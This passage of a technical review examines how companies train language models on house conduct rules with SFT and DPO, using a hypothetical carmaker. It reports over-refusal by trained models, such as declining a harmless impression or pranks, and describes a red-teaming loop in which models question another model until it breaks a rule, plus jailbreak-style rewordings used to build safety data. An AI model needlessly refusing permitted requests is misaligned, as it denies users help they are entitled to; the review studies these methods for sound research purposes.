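This may be because the low learning rate left the model almost unchanged, or because little remained to learn after SFT. Padhi and colleagues print both models' answers to three randomly chosen test questions, and all of the answers comply with the guidelines. For example, both models say that an employee who knows of a planned acquisition must not buy the target company's shares, and the DPO model adds the penalties. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what DPO could do with such pairs.

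Retrieval lowered the trained models' scores, most sharply on the guidelines, where the SFT model's score fell from 0.603 to 0.389. Padhi and colleagues saw a decline even with perfect retrieval, and they suspect a conflict between what the model has learned and the text in the prompt. A simpler explanation is that the training examples contained only questions and answers, so prompts with a retrieved passage were unfamiliar to the model.

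When both models used retrieval, the raw-text model beat the SFT model in about 60% of comparisons on the guidelines. This seems to conflict with the argument that raw text teaches only vocabulary, although the retrieved passage in the prompt may explain most of the raw-text model's performance. The results don't include a raw-text model without retrieval, which would have tested the argument directly.

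They also omit the original Mistral model, with or without retrieval. This is the more serious gap, because a company that decides against training would use an instruction-tuned model with the relevant rules in its prompt. The experiment doesn't show whether training on 287,000 synthetic examples works better than that.

### The test questions and the judge

The same generator produced the training and test questions. With more than 1,500 SFT questions per chunk, many test questions probably had a near-duplicate in the training data. Employees' own questions would be vaguer and might involve several policies at once. Achintalwar and colleagues had suggested a better source, the questions and answers in a company's policy training materials.

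Measures of word overlap are a poor guide to compliance. *Prometheus 2* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024) explains that they can fail to recognise a good answer that differs from the reference. For a conduct policy, it matters more that they can give a high score to a wrong answer, since "you may share this" and "you may not share this" differ by only one word. In IBM's results for the guidelines, the SFT model with retrieval has a higher BLEU score than the raw-text model but a much lower win rate according to the judge.

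The judge, Prometheus 2, agreed with human raters only 72 to 86% of the time on three sets of paired answers, excluding ties. Its developers advise combining it with human evaluation, but Padhi and colleagues considered a human study infeasible. The order of the answers also affected the verdicts. On the Declaration, the SFT model beat the raw-text model 71.5% of the time when its answer came first and 54.9% when it came second.

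The judge may also have favoured the trained models because of their style. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained small models on the answers of large ones and then used large models as judges. Judges often favoured models trained on answers from the judge or a related model. The average bias score was 23.6% when the judge had written the training answers, and 19 to 22% when a descendant of the judge had written them. One pair of judges showed almost no bias.

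Prometheus 2 is a further-trained version of Mixtral-8x7B, which was also IBM's teacher model. Some of the SFT model's lead over the raw-text model may therefore reflect a style it shares with Prometheus 2. This problem affects the comparison between SFT and DPO less, because both models learned from Mixtral.

Padhi and colleagues report no test of over-refusal, but they present some hand-picked answers from the model trained on the Declaration as improvements. When a user asks for an impression of Donald Trump, the original Mistral gives one, while the trained model replies that it can't do impressions. When another user asks for pranks to play on someone in the bathroom, the original lists eight, most of them mild, and the trained model declines. The first refusal looks like over-refusal, because the Declaration protects freedom of expression and contains nothing against impressions of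 politicians. A few selected answers can't establish how often this happens.

IBM's pairs were not designed to prevent needless refusals. Some rejected answers may have been needless refusals, since an answer that contradicts a chunk permitting something may be too strict, but IBM did not ask for any in its prompt. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a report on an open model from the chipmaker Nvidia, describes pairs made to prevent such refusals. For a safe request, the chosen answer is a normal reply and the rejected one is a refusal. Nvidia used these pairs to train a reward model, but the same format works for DPO. AutoVia could use the question about the Vertex and the Summit, with both cars' ratings in the chosen answer and "I can't compare cars" as the rejected one.

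### Violating answers written to order

A teacher given IBM's prompt, with AutoVia's two rules as the passage, might write this question: "A parent asks AutoVia's assistant whether the Vertex is safer than the Corvane Trail. How should the assistant respond?"

The faithful answer might be: "It should give the Vertex's published safety rating, but it must not compare the Vertex with the Trail."

The unfaithful answer might be: "It should compare the two cars in detail, because AutoVia encourages comparisons with competitors."

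The unfaithful answer misstates the rule without breaking it. A real assistant would break the rule by telling the parent that the Trail did worse in the side-impact test, probably without mentioning any policy. Making the unfaithful answer less likely may do little to prevent this violation.

This difference is hard to see with IBM's guidelines because they govern employees, so an assistant that explains them correctly to an employee is doing its job. AutoVia's rules govern the assistant itself, which has to follow them even when a customer's question doesn't mention them. Knowledge of a rule can carry over into behaviour, as the refusals of the model trained on the Declaration suggest, but IBM's main test included only the kind of question that the teacher had written.

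Even with a customer's question, a teacher asked to write a violation may exaggerate it, for instance by calling the Trail a death trap. *SpecAlign*, which instead provokes a model into violations, similarly says that examples a single model writes directly are often too simple or superficial to expose subtle violations.

Unrealistic violations can also interfere with DPO. If the model would almost never give the rejected answer, making it even rarer gains little and, as Mouiche and Bahi explain, can shift probability among the other answers in harmful ways. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls the result a squeezing effect, in which probability concentrates on words that are already very likely and the model can get stuck repeating them. SFT on the faithful answers may worsen the problem by making the contradictory answers even less likely before DPO starts.

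*3D-Properties* (2024) illustrates this with a toy model. Rejected answers started with a probability of 0.12 if they represented answers sampled from the model itself, and 0.02 if they represented answers from elsewhere. The side effects were relatively mild when both answers in a pair came from the model. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* proposes extending the earlier training data to make rejected answers more likely before DPO begins, which for a company would mean first teaching its model to break the policy.

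IBM did not publish the initial probabilities of its rejected answers, so these effects are only a possible reason for DPO's small contribution.

### Rules written for the data generator

IBM's Granite.Trust Policy Tools, from August 2026, start from rules instead of chunks. Baracaldo and colleagues object that in the 2024 method, the people responsible for a policy cannot directly verify it. A lawyer can approve the guidelines, but the teacher model decides what each chunk means for a particular question. In the new tools, people write each rule in the form that the generator uses. An entry for AutoVia might look like this, with a few technical fields left out:

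```
risk: competitor_comparison
description: Requests to compare AutoVia's cars with other makers' cars
short_reply_type: PARTIAL_RESPONSE
policy:
  reply_cannot_contain:
    - Claims that an AutoVia car is better or worse than a competitor's
    - Ratings or faults of a competitor's car
  reply_may_contain:
    - Published safety ratings of AutoVia's own cars
    - Directions to the regulator's public ratings
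```

The reply type specifies what the generator should do in a good answer. The options include an explicit refusal, a polite change of subject, a transfer to a human and a partial response, which answers only the permitted part of a request. The format also allows different rules for the same subject in different places. Where adults may drink, a tourism assistant in one of IBM's examples refuses to help minors get beer. Where alcohol is illegal, it politely redirects every request about alcohol and may suggest other drinks.

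The generator uses the entry in five steps. A model writes requests that would lead to a violation, and a second step removes near-duplicates. Granite Guardian, IBM's filter model, then discards any request that does not violate the policy. Next, a model writes a compliant reply to each remaining request, using the list of permitted content. Finally, Granite Guardian discards replies that break the rules.

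The output is a set of forbidden requests, each with one compliant reply. This data suits SFT, but DPO would also need a violating answer to each request. The list of forbidden content could help produce those answers. A model told to include a fault of the competitor's car would probably write a more realistic violation than one told to contradict a passage.

Baracaldo and colleagues warn that training on harmless requests that slip into the data leads to over-refusal. They found that the new version's request filter removed requests that only resembled forbidden ones. But IBM's *Safety Refusal*, the generator's documentation, confirms that the filter also drops borderline requests. AutoVia's data would therefore contain many refused requests for comparisons with the Trail and no answered questions about the Vertex and the Summit. The Arabic study of models trained only on refusals shows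 how quickly such data can produce over-refusal, so the company would have to get helpful answers to permitted borderline requests from another source and add them.

Writing the rules down also revealed that, for some risks, open models struggled to write violating requests and produced harmless ones instead. The earlier version of the generator had no policy to check against, so it accepted these without warning. To address this, IBM gave the model more seed examples. Baracaldo and colleagues say they successfully trained models on the new data, but they publish no rates of compliance or over-refusal.

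The format still leaves some decisions to the wrong people. In a small trial, three legal experts wrote a new policy from scratch. They understood the format easily and copied the file into Word to edit it, but left the technical fields, including the reply type, empty. Participants in IBM's larger trial had also mostly ignored these fields. Baracaldo and colleagues suggest that software developers can fill them in later. At AutoVia, a developer would then decide whether a parent who asks about the Trail gets the Vertex's safety rating or only a refusal.

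## Training experiments: pairs collected by provoking violations

IBM's teacher model wrote violating answers on request, which made it likely to misstate a rule instead of breaking it. *SpecAlign*, from June 2026, uses answers in which a model actually broke a rule. Wang, Huang and colleagues have one language model question another until it gives such an answer, which becomes the rejected half of a pair. The target model, which they intend to train, then writes the compliant half with the rules in its prompt.

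### From a rulebook to a short specification

The roughly 150 rules come mainly from OpenAI's Model Spec and range from bans on erotica and extremist agendas to advice on tone and mathematical notation. A few, such as one that supports "a sense of brotherhood", are closer to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

Each rule first gets four labels:

- Direction records whether the rule asks for something or forbids it.
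- Stage records which part of the assistant's work the rule governs: its basic mission, its handling of the request, the content of the answer, or the final check.
- Domain is the subject, such as safety, privacy or truthfulness.
- Family is a group of rules with similar meanings, which a clustering program forms from the text.

GPT-4o-mini chose the directions and domains, and two people chose the stages. When people checked two samples of 64 rules, they agreed with the model on 97.6% of directions and 94.6% of domains.

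The system then samples 8 to 13 rules to form what Wang and colleagues call a specification, a short policy that could plausibly govern one product. Each specification has at least one rule from each stage and a limited share of positive rules. The sampling also favours rules from many different domains and families. AutoVia could fit its whole policy into one specification, with its two rules about cars alongside others on topics such as privacy and tone.

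### Deciding which rule wins

Rules in the same specification can conflict, so SpecAlign sorts them by priority. Rules about the assistant's mission come first, followed by those on requests, content and final checks. Within each of these groups, absolute bans precede other bans, and bans precede positive rules. If two rules still tie, one with stated exceptions precedes one without, and any remaining tie goes to the more detailed rule.

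This order gives a sensible result for AutoVia. When a parent asks about the Vertex and the Trail, the rule on publishing safety ratings conflicts with the ban on comparisons. Both rules concern content, so the ban takes priority, and the assistant gives only the Vertex's rating.

Ranking rules by stage first also produces some odd results. For example, a rule about "big-picture thinking" outranks the ban on sexual content involving minors. No company would choose that order deliberately, though the two rules would rarely conflict.

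OpenAI instead settles conflicts by authority. In one of its examples, a user asks the assistant to roast them, and the request should generally override the default rule against abuse. SpecAlign's rulebook contains both a ban on abuse and a permission to roast users who ask for it, but its sorting would put the ban first, the opposite of what OpenAI intends. The Model Spec also includes many defaults that users or developers may override. None of SpecAlign's labels identifies them, so training could turn a default into something closer to a fixed rule. A company whose policy has its own exceptions and levels of authority would need to add a label for them.

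The order may have had little effect on the data. The published instructions tell the judge to report a violation if an answer breaks any rule, and they don't mention priorities. When two rules conflict so that every possible answer breaks one of them, a judge that followed these instructions would reject every answer.

### The search for a violation

Four roles take part in the search, each played by a language model:

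1. A planner receives the specification, a starting scenario related to one of its rules, and up to three examples from earlier successful searches. It proposes an approach.
2. A questioner turns the approach into a natural-sounding request.
3. An answerer replies.
4. A judge decides whether the reply breaks a rule. A further judge rates how helpful the reply is.

The questioner tries for up to five rounds to get a reply that breaks a rule. Once a reply does, the search ends and the target model answers the same question with the rules in its prompt. A pool of up to 1,000 successful examples guides later searches. The system keeps near-duplicates out of this pool and swaps the questioner and answerer after each success so that the questions stay varied.

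Suppose the starting scenario is a parent choosing a family car. The planner suggests mentioning the car the parent already owns, so that a comparison comes up naturally. In the first round, the questioner writes, "We have two small children and we're replacing our Trail with a Vertex. What are its crash ratings?" The answerer describes only the Vertex, and the judge finds no violation.

In the second round, the questioner writes, "We're replacing our Trail with a Vertex. Will the children be better protected in a side impact?" The answerer replies, "Yes. The Trail did worse in that test, so the Vertex is a real improvement for anyone in the back." The judge reports a breach of the competitor rule, and the reply becomes the rejected answer.

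With AutoVia's rules in its prompt, the target model might then write, "I can't compare the Vertex with other makers' cars, but NHTSA gives it five stars overall and also publishes side-impact results for each model."

### An answerer without the rules

The prompt that Wang and colleagues publish for the answerer contains only an instruction to give a helpful, safe and responsible reply. It includes none of the rules, although they describe the answerer as trying to follow the specification. The violations therefore come from a model that had never seen the rules.

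This makes the violations realistic in one respect, because before training AutoVia's own model has not learned the competitor rule either and would probably make similar mistakes. But it also means that a company may not need most of the loop. Provocation helps with rules that providers already teach their models, such as a ban on gore. A model that has not learned AutoVia's competitor rule would probably break it the first time a parent asked which car was safer.

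Wang and colleagues compared seven models as the answerer, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-4.7. They measured how often the search succeeded and how many words the two answers in a pair shared. GPT-5.2 broke few rules and so yielded few pairs. GLM-4.7 did better on both measures, and they chose the GLM family, although their cost figures list a different GLM model, GLM-4.5-Air.

GPT-5.2 had an advantage here because most of the rules came from the Model Spec, which OpenAI trains its models on. It could follow many of the rules without being shown them. It would have no such advantage with AutoVia's rules, so a company should run its own comparison before ruling out a strong model as the answerer.

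### Hard negatives

Researchers call a rejected answer a hard negative if it closely resembles the preferred answer but is worse. An easy negative may break the rule and also differ from the compliant answer in tone, length and subject, and a model can reduce the DPO loss by learning any of these differences. A hard negative has fewer irrelevant differences for the model to learn. *HPS* (2025) argues for penalising hard negatives more heavily than obviously bad answers, so that the model learns to distinguish between closely ranked answers.

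Wang and colleagues present SpecAlign's rejected answers as hard negatives because they are close in meaning to the compliant ones. This similarity is weak evidence that the negatives are hard, since any two replies about the Vertex's side-impact protection would be close in meaning. GLM also usually wrote the rejected answer, while the target model wrote the chosen one, so DPO could reduce the loss partly by making the target model sound less like GLM. Pairs that are truly similar can cause the likelihood displacement described above, and Wang and colleagues don't report whether their chosen answers became more or less likely.

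How much hard negatives matter is also uncertain. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) finds, from theory and experiments on several tasks, that results depend mainly on the quality of the chosen answers and much less on the quality of the rejected ones. *Rethinking DPO* finds that the rejected answers dominate the loss. These findings are compatible, because an answer can strongly influence training without improving the final model.

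If the chosen answers matter most, SpecAlign's published algorithm has a gap. It searches extensively for violations but never checks the chosen answer, which may come from a model with only 8 billion parameters that has to follow up to 13 rules at once. The example program in *DPO Dataset Generation*, a guide to SpecAlign's accompanying software, judges both answers again. It keeps a pair only if the rejected answer breaks the rules, the chosen one doesn't, and the chosen one scores at least 0.7 for helpfulness. For more careful chosen answers, the guide also suggests working out why the rejected answer broke the rule and then meeting the same need without breaking it.

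Some of the violations are also doubtful. In the one successful search that Wang and colleagues print in detail, the questioner asks the assistant to imagine running a struggling clinic that a donor will rescue if one private patient gets priority. The reply recommends treating patients by medical need and negotiating with the donor, and includes a point headed "Long-term sustainability". The judge still marked the reply as a minor violation because it did not show enough big-picture thinking about the user's long-term goals.

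The judge's instructions encourage such verdicts by telling it to be strict and flag doubtful cases. Training on this pair would make a reasonable answer less likely. A strict judge can find fault with almost any answer under a vague rule about tone or breadth of vision. AutoVia's competitor rule is more concrete, so labels based on it would probably be more reliable.

### Compliance before and after training

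Wang and colleagues made ten specifications and generated 277 to 720 pairs for each, 5,700 in total. They trained three instruction-tuned open models separately on each specification: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and GPT-oss-20B.

Training began with SFT on about 4,000 examples from Alpaca, a general dataset of harmless requests and answers, followed by a mixture of SFT and DPO in a ratio of 1:3. An appendix describes the procedure differently, with an extra round of SFT on 2,000 compliant answers before DPO. No specification had that many pairs, so these answers must have included repeats or come from several specifications. If they came from several, the ten trained models for each starting point were less separate than the design suggests.

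GPT-4o-mini marked the trained models' answers to new questions from 0 to 1 on every rule in the specification. The compliance score is the average of these marks. The table shows averages over the ten specifications, along with results from three tests of side effects. Beaver-Unsafe measures unsafe answers, while FalseReject and XSTest measure needless refusals.

| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | GPT-oss-20B |
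|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance score (higher is better) | 0.73 → 0.80 | 0.89 → 0.93 | 0.83 → 0.92 |
| Beaver-Unsafe: unsafe answers | 59% → 52% | 51% → 43% | 49% → 44% |
| FalseReject: harmless requests answered | 61% → 80% | 64% → 81% | 39% → 59% |
| XSTest: reported over-refusal | 28% → 27% | 51% → 32% | 51% → 34% |

Compliance rose in all 30 combinations of model and specification. The paper's text gives the absolute gains as 1.8% to 26.9%, but those figures are relative gains. The 26.9% is Llama's rise from 0.52 to 0.66 on one specification, or 0.14 in absolute terms. GPT-oss had a larger relative gain of 32.3%, rising from 0.70 to 0.92 on another specification. In absolute terms, the gains range from about 0.02 to 0.23.

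The score averages compliance across rules instead of counting the answers that fully comply, so it is hard to tell from it what a customer would see. If an AutoVia assistant breaks the competitor rule outright but keeps nine other rules, its answer scores 0.9. An average of 0.93 could mean that seven in ten answers broke one rule completely. Rules that are irrelevant to the question also raise the score, since almost any answer about crash ratings will comply with a rule against erotica. A company should report compliance with each rule separately, especially for the rules that matter most to it.

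As in IBM's experiment, SpecAlign's results don't include the original model with the rules in its prompt. The comparison would have been easy, because SpecAlign uses that setup to produce its compliant answers.

### What the baselines isolate

The general Alpaca training does not account for the whole gain in compliance, because SpecAlign also scored higher than versions of the three models that had only SFT. Wang and colleagues don't make clear whether these versions were trained on the compliant answers or only on Alpaca. If they were trained only on Alpaca, the comparison shows that training on the specifications helps, but not that the violating answers do. SFT on the compliant answers alone might have worked about as well, as it did at IBM.

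The learning rate may help explain why DPO seems to have a larger effect here than it did at IBM. Padhi and colleagues set it much lower for DPO than for SFT, while Wang and colleagues set it 2.5 times higher. Compliance in Wang and colleagues' experiments also depended on the mixture, peaking at the 1:3 ratio with a gain of 0.10 and falling when DPO's share rose further. They don't say whether they chose the ratio using the same questions as in the final test. If they did, the final scores would be slightly too favourable.

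Wang and colleagues also compared SpecAlign with four other methods on Llama. Two, GRPO and RLOO, are forms of reinforcement learning that score several answers to a question and favour the higher-scoring ones. Both used SpecAlign's pairs and ended with lower compliance than SpecAlign. But these methods need a score for every new answer, and Wang and colleagues don't explain how they derived scores from fixed pairs. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how a well-designed reward based on the rules would perform.

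The other two methods build their own training data from the same starting questions. SPIN uses self-play, in which the model learns to prefer existing good answers to its own earlier ones, and DebateGPT uses answers refined through debate between models. SpecAlign beat both, which is unsurprising because neither has a step that focuses on the rules used in the test.

Wang and colleagues then removed parts of SpecAlign one at a time: the interaction between several models, the pool of past successes, and the swapping of roles. Each removal lowered compliance, but every reduced version still scored higher than the untrained model. The results appear only in a chart without margins of error, so it is hard to tell how much each part contributes. A company could reasonably start with a simple version and add parts only if its own tests show a benefit.

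Cost is unlikely to be the deciding factor. Wang and colleagues estimate $0.0382 per pair, with about two-thirds going to the judges. At that price, all 5,700 pairs would cost about $218. The estimate covers only successful searches, which average two rounds, while a failed search uses all five. If half the searches failed and each failure cost two and a half times as much as a success, a usable pair would cost about 13 cents. Paying people to write and review the rules would cost far more.

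### Did the pairs reduce over-refusal?

Wang and colleagues conclude that the models became more precise about the rules, not more cautious in general. The refusal scores appear to support this, but they have three problems.

The side-effect tests appear to be small. Most of the scores are multiples of 1/59, which suggests about 59 prompts per test, though the paper and its appendices don't give a number. If so, one prompt changes a score by 1.7 percentage points, and Qwen's average improvement on XSTest amounts to about 11 prompts. All ten trained versions improved, but they probably answered the same prompts, so this is much weaker evidence than ten independent tests would be.

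The reported over-refusal rate on XSTest seems to count correct refusals as well as needless ones. Llama's scores are consistent with a test of 450 prompts, the size of the full set, which includes unsafe prompts that a model should refuse. If the smaller samples for Qwen and GPT-oss contained the same mixture, part of the apparent improvement could be a failure to refuse unsafe prompts. The starting rate of 51% also suggests that unsafe prompts were included. It would be very high for safe prompts alone, since even SafeDPO refused far fewer of those.

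Finally, the Alpaca training may have caused the change. All its requests are harmless, and SFT on thousands of them teaches a model to answer rather than refuse. Wang and colleagues tested the SFT-only models for compliance but not for over-refusal, so we cannot separate the effect of Alpaca from that of the pairs. On XSTest, Qwen's over-refusal rate fell by 15 to 20 points and GPT-oss's by 15 to 24, whichever rules they had learned, as one would expect if Alpaca were responsible.

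On the other hand, unsafe answers on Beaver-Unsafe became less common on average for all three models. A model that had simply become more likely to answer should have given more of them, though the pairs may have offset that effect.

The other scores suggest that something in the set-up, such as a limit on answer length, may have lowered the untrained models' results. Before training, Llama passed only 12% of the prompts in IFEval, a test of following exact instructions, which is surprisingly low for an instruction-tuned model. Training raised GPT-oss's score on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, from 5.4 to an average of 7.7 out of 10, although most of the test's questions have little to do with conduct rules. The same problem could have inflated the gains in compliance.

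AutoVia could easily settle the question about Alpaca for its own model. It would train one copy on the general data alone and another on the general data plus the pairs, then ask both about the Vertex and the Summit.

### Agreement between judges

Wang and colleagues report that people mostly agreed with their judges, though neither of their checks was fully independent. Two doctoral students checked the compliance scores and agreed with the judge on 96.9% of the answers, but they saw its marks first, which makes people more likely to agree.

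The two students and GPT-5.2 rated the labels on the training pairs, and all three agreed on 93.7% of the pairs. Wang and colleagues describe GPT-5.2 as separate from the judges that produced the data, but their cost table lists it as the model behind both judges.

Agreement was much lower in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025), which used harder questions and the whole Model Spec. The researchers generated requests that force a choice between two worthwhile values. In one, an employee wants a paragraph promising the board, without caveats, that a move to cloud computing will halve IT costs. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged OpenAI models' answers as compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous.

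Any two of these judges agreed about 70% of the time. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.42, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Much of the disagreement came from different interpretations of the rules. Wang and colleagues' raters reached a kappa of 0.91. Agreement on edge queries is probably closer to 0.42, though 0.91 may hold for plain violations of a short list of rules.

### Partial rulebooks and flawed rules

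Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a specification of 8 to 13 sampled rules only approximates a full policy document. Such a small sample can miss many conflicts between rules. If the rules were sampled purely at random from a pool of 150, two particular rules would appear together in about one specification in 220, so ten specifications would have only about a 5% chance of including any given conflict.

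The preference for rules from different families probably makes this worse, because conflicting rules often cover the same subject, as with the ban on abuse and the permission to roast a willing user. A company with a long policy should therefore choose some combinations deliberately, starting with rules that its staff already find hard to reconcile. AutoVia's two rules about cars belong in the same specification, because the question about the Trail involves both.

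Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that gaps and contradictions in a policy carry over into the trained model. Zhang and colleagues offer a way to find some of these flaws before training. They looked for questions on which all five of the OpenAI models they tested failed to comply. This happened in 1.1% of randomly chosen scenarios, but in 5.1% of those where the models' answers differed most. They argue that when very different answers all fail, the rules may be at fault, since a clear policy should allow at least one of them.

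A company could run the same kind of test on its edge queries before generating any pairs. AutoVia might find that judges disagree about whether directing a parent to the Trail's public ratings counts as a comparison. Its lawyers could then settle the question and rewrite the rule, which is much easier than correcting a model trained on several hundred inconsistent pairs.

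## Controlled comparisons: which answer pairs work, and how many

IBM generated 164,000 answer pairs from one document, while SpecAlign used a few hundred for each policy. The two projects differ in too many other ways for a comparison to show how many pairs a company needs or who should write them. Several other studies start from the same model each time and vary mainly one property of the data. Most of them cover universal harms, so their numbers may not apply to a company's own rules. They still help explain why some pairs work better than others.

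### How many pairs

The most direct evidence on the number of answer pairs comes from *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025), by Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center. They gave a further round of DPO to four finished models whose developers had already given them safety training. Two were Llama-3.1-Instruct models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and two were Qwen-2.5-Instruct models, with 7 and 72 billion.

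The team built a dataset called Egida from 2,949 dangerous requests on 27 topics, such as cybercrime and fake news. They also reworded each request in about 20 ways that can get round a model's refusals, for a total of 61,830 prompts. The rejected answers were unsafe ones that the model being trained had itself given. The chosen answers came from two other models, Mistral 7B and Phi 3 Small, which were told to reply as harmlessly as possible. This produced 2,153 to 6,410 pairs per model.

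The tests covered topics and rewordings that were not in the training data. After training on all the pairs, the share of test prompts that got an unsafe answer fell by 10 to 30 percentage points. Three of the models made most of this gain within the first 2,000 pairs, while the small Qwen model improved steadily throughout. The number of pairs mattered more than the number of topics they covered. Model family mattered more than model size. After 1,000 pairs, the 8-billion-parameter Llama was safer than the 72-billion-parameter Qwen.

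Training was cheap. The longest runs would cost about $3 for a small model and $20 for a large one at cloud prices, although the large models needed 64 processors at once to fit in memory. Over the whole project, the safety tests used about twice as much energy as the training.

The side effects varied by model. All four did about as well as before on multiple-choice tests of general ability, but the large Llama's score on open-ended questions fell sharply. That score measures word overlap with the correct answer, so a change of style could explain part of the fall. But the large Llama's refusal rate on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look toxic, also climbed after 2,000 pairs and passed 20% at close to 4,000. The other three models stayed fairly stable.

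With 50,000 training examples, the small Llama refused up to 35% of the standard OR-Bench prompts and 70% of a harder subset. The large Qwen remained stable even with 100,000 examples. But the extra examples came from other datasets and had not been through Egida's checks, so the larger training sets may have been lower in quality. The team also counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I apologize", which can count a helpful answer that opens politely as a refusal.

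A company should not treat 2,000 as a target. Egida's models already refused many dangerous requests, and the training extended that behaviour. Their improvement on new topics suggests that universal harms have enough in common for a model to generalise from one to another. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) found similar generalisation in models with no earlier alignment. After SFT on another model's answers to prompts about violence, OLMo-3-7B gave safe answers to 96% of test prompts about violence and almost 100% of those about cybercrime, which was not in the training data.

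House rules may have no such common theme. Learning not to compare the Vertex with the Trail is unlikely to teach a model AutoVia's rules on customers' personal data. House rules may be more like house style, which Karouzos and colleagues also tested, by training models to summarise either informal Reddit posts or news articles. The same teacher model wrote both sets of preferred summaries. When tested on news, models trained with DPO on the news summaries had a win rate of 78.5%, against 62.9% for those trained with DPO on the Reddit summaries. Using only a tenth of the news data changed the win rate by less than 1.5 points. A few hundred pairs based on real customers' questions may therefore be more useful than thousands on loosely related subjects.

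AutoVia could find out how many pairs it needs by training copies of the model on, say, 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 pairs. It would stop adding pairs when compliance levels off or when the model starts refusing customers' questions about the Vertex and the Summit.

### Who writes the answers

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *More is Less* that pairing compliant answers from a stronger model with violating answers from the model being trained can work badly. This pairing seems natural because a company often has access to a stronger model.

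They first trained six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters using SFT for general ability and safety. They then ran DPO on the same 10,000 safety prompts, changing only where the two answers came from. The table shows the percentage of 100 harmful test prompts for which GPT-4o gave the model's answer the highest of five harmfulness scores.

| Model | GPT-4o's answer chosen, own answer rejected | Best and worst from six models | Best and worst from eleven models | Best and worst of own answers |
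|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 53 | 39 | 25 | 10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56 | 26 | 30 | 16 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 30 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 52 | 17 | 5 | 3 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 66 | 45 | 30 | 27 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 66 | 40 | 39 | 29 |

Pairs made entirely from a model's own answers gave the safest result for all six models, though some of the gaps were only two or three prompts. The source of the answers made almost no difference on five standard tests of general ability, so a team that checked only those tests would have missed the differences in safety.

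The comparison with GPT-4o exaggerates how much it matters who wrote the answers. A reward model selected the best and worst answers for the last three columns, but in the first column GPT-4o's answer was always "chosen" and the model's own always "rejected", even if both were safe, so the model may have learned nothing about safety from some of those pairs. The advantage of a model's own answers is smaller in the last three columns, which are a fairer comparison. The results tables also omit the models' scores before DPO, so it is unclear whether GPT-4o's answers made the models less safe or just didn't help.

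### Learning the writer instead of the rule

Wang, Chen and colleagues suspect that the models learned to recognise who had written an answer. SpecAlign's pairs carry the same risk. When each writer supplies only preferred or only rejected answers, style predicts the label perfectly and may be easier to learn than the rule.

Suppose GPT-4o writes AutoVia's compliant answers in a warm tone with bullet points, AutoVia's model writes the violating ones in plain paragraphs, and each answer is 100 words long. If training raises the log-probability of each word in the compliant answer by 0.2 nats on average, and lowers that of each word in the violating answer by the same amount, the gap between the answers grows by 40 nats. With β at 0.1, the margin is 4 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.02. The model could achieve this by changing its style alone. DPO's gradient weight for the pair is then about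 2% of its maximum, so further training on the pair does little to teach the rule. The finished assistant might adopt the warm tone and bullet points but still compare the Vertex with the Trail.

The training records fit this explanation. The loss dropped almost to zero within the first few steps with GPT-4o's answers, but fell slowly with the model's own. The researchers also trained a simple linear classifier to tell chosen answers from rejected ones. It separated the GPT-4o pairs almost perfectly but often confused the chosen and rejected answers in the model's own pairs. Across the datasets, the safest models came from pairs that were moderately easy to separate. When the two answers were too hard to tell apart, the difference in safety was probably too weak or inconsistent to learn.

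Removing obvious differences between the chosen and rejected answers did not solve the problem. In one test, the chosen answers came from the original dataset and the rejected ones from the model, and the model gave highly harmful answers to 51% of harmful prompts. The rate was 49% after matching the answers' average length, 60% after cleaning up stray formatting, and 53% after keeping only pairs with equal relevance scores. The model may have been using subtler cues, or the labels may have been poor.

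Egida shows that training can work even when the chosen and rejected answers come from different models. A filter model checked that each chosen answer was safe and each rejected one unsafe, so every pair differed in safety. The training also started from finished models and used very low learning rates.

A company can avoid much of the risk by having its own model write the compliant answer with the rules in the prompt and the violating answer without them. If it needs a stronger model's help, each model should write some answers of both kinds. A classifier can then check for differences in style, but AutoVia should run it on answers to permitted questions. On answers to forbidden questions, the classifier could tell the two kinds apart by ratings for the Trail alone, which is the difference the model is supposed to learn.

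### When a model's own answers are good enough

Researchers call answers "on-policy" if the model being trained writes them in its current state, and "off-policy" if they come from elsewhere. ("Policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for the model itself.) On-policy answers are not always the better choice. *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds over two rounds of DPO, using the same prompts for both and the same preference model to label every pair. It measured general helpfulness by win rate, adjusted for answer length.

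In the first round, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gained 9.5 points from its own answers and 3.1 from a dataset of other models' answers. Zephyr-7B, a weaker model that had only been through SFT, gained 5.6 points from its own answers and 12.7 from the other models'. Once Zephyr had trained on the other models' answers, its own became more useful, adding 12.5 points in the second round against 3.0. Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, got slightly worse in the first round when it trained on its own answers.

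Sun and colleagues conclude that a weak model first needs varied examples, because it seldom produces a good answer to learn from. A stronger model benefits more from high-quality answers close to what it already writes. They propose a test of which stage a model has reached. For each prompt, a judge compares two of the model's own answers with two from the other source. If the model's own answers win more than half the comparisons, they are the better training data. Before training, Llama's answers won 62%, Zephyr's 40% and Phi-2's 23%, which matches the first-round results. The test failed once, for a Zephyr model that had already trained on its own answers.

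An instruction-tuned model is probably closer to Llama than to Phi-2 in general ability, but it may still be weak at following a new rule. AutoVia could run the same test and judge the answers on compliance. If its model, with the rules in the prompt, writes more compliant answers about the Trail than a larger model does, it should write its own training data.

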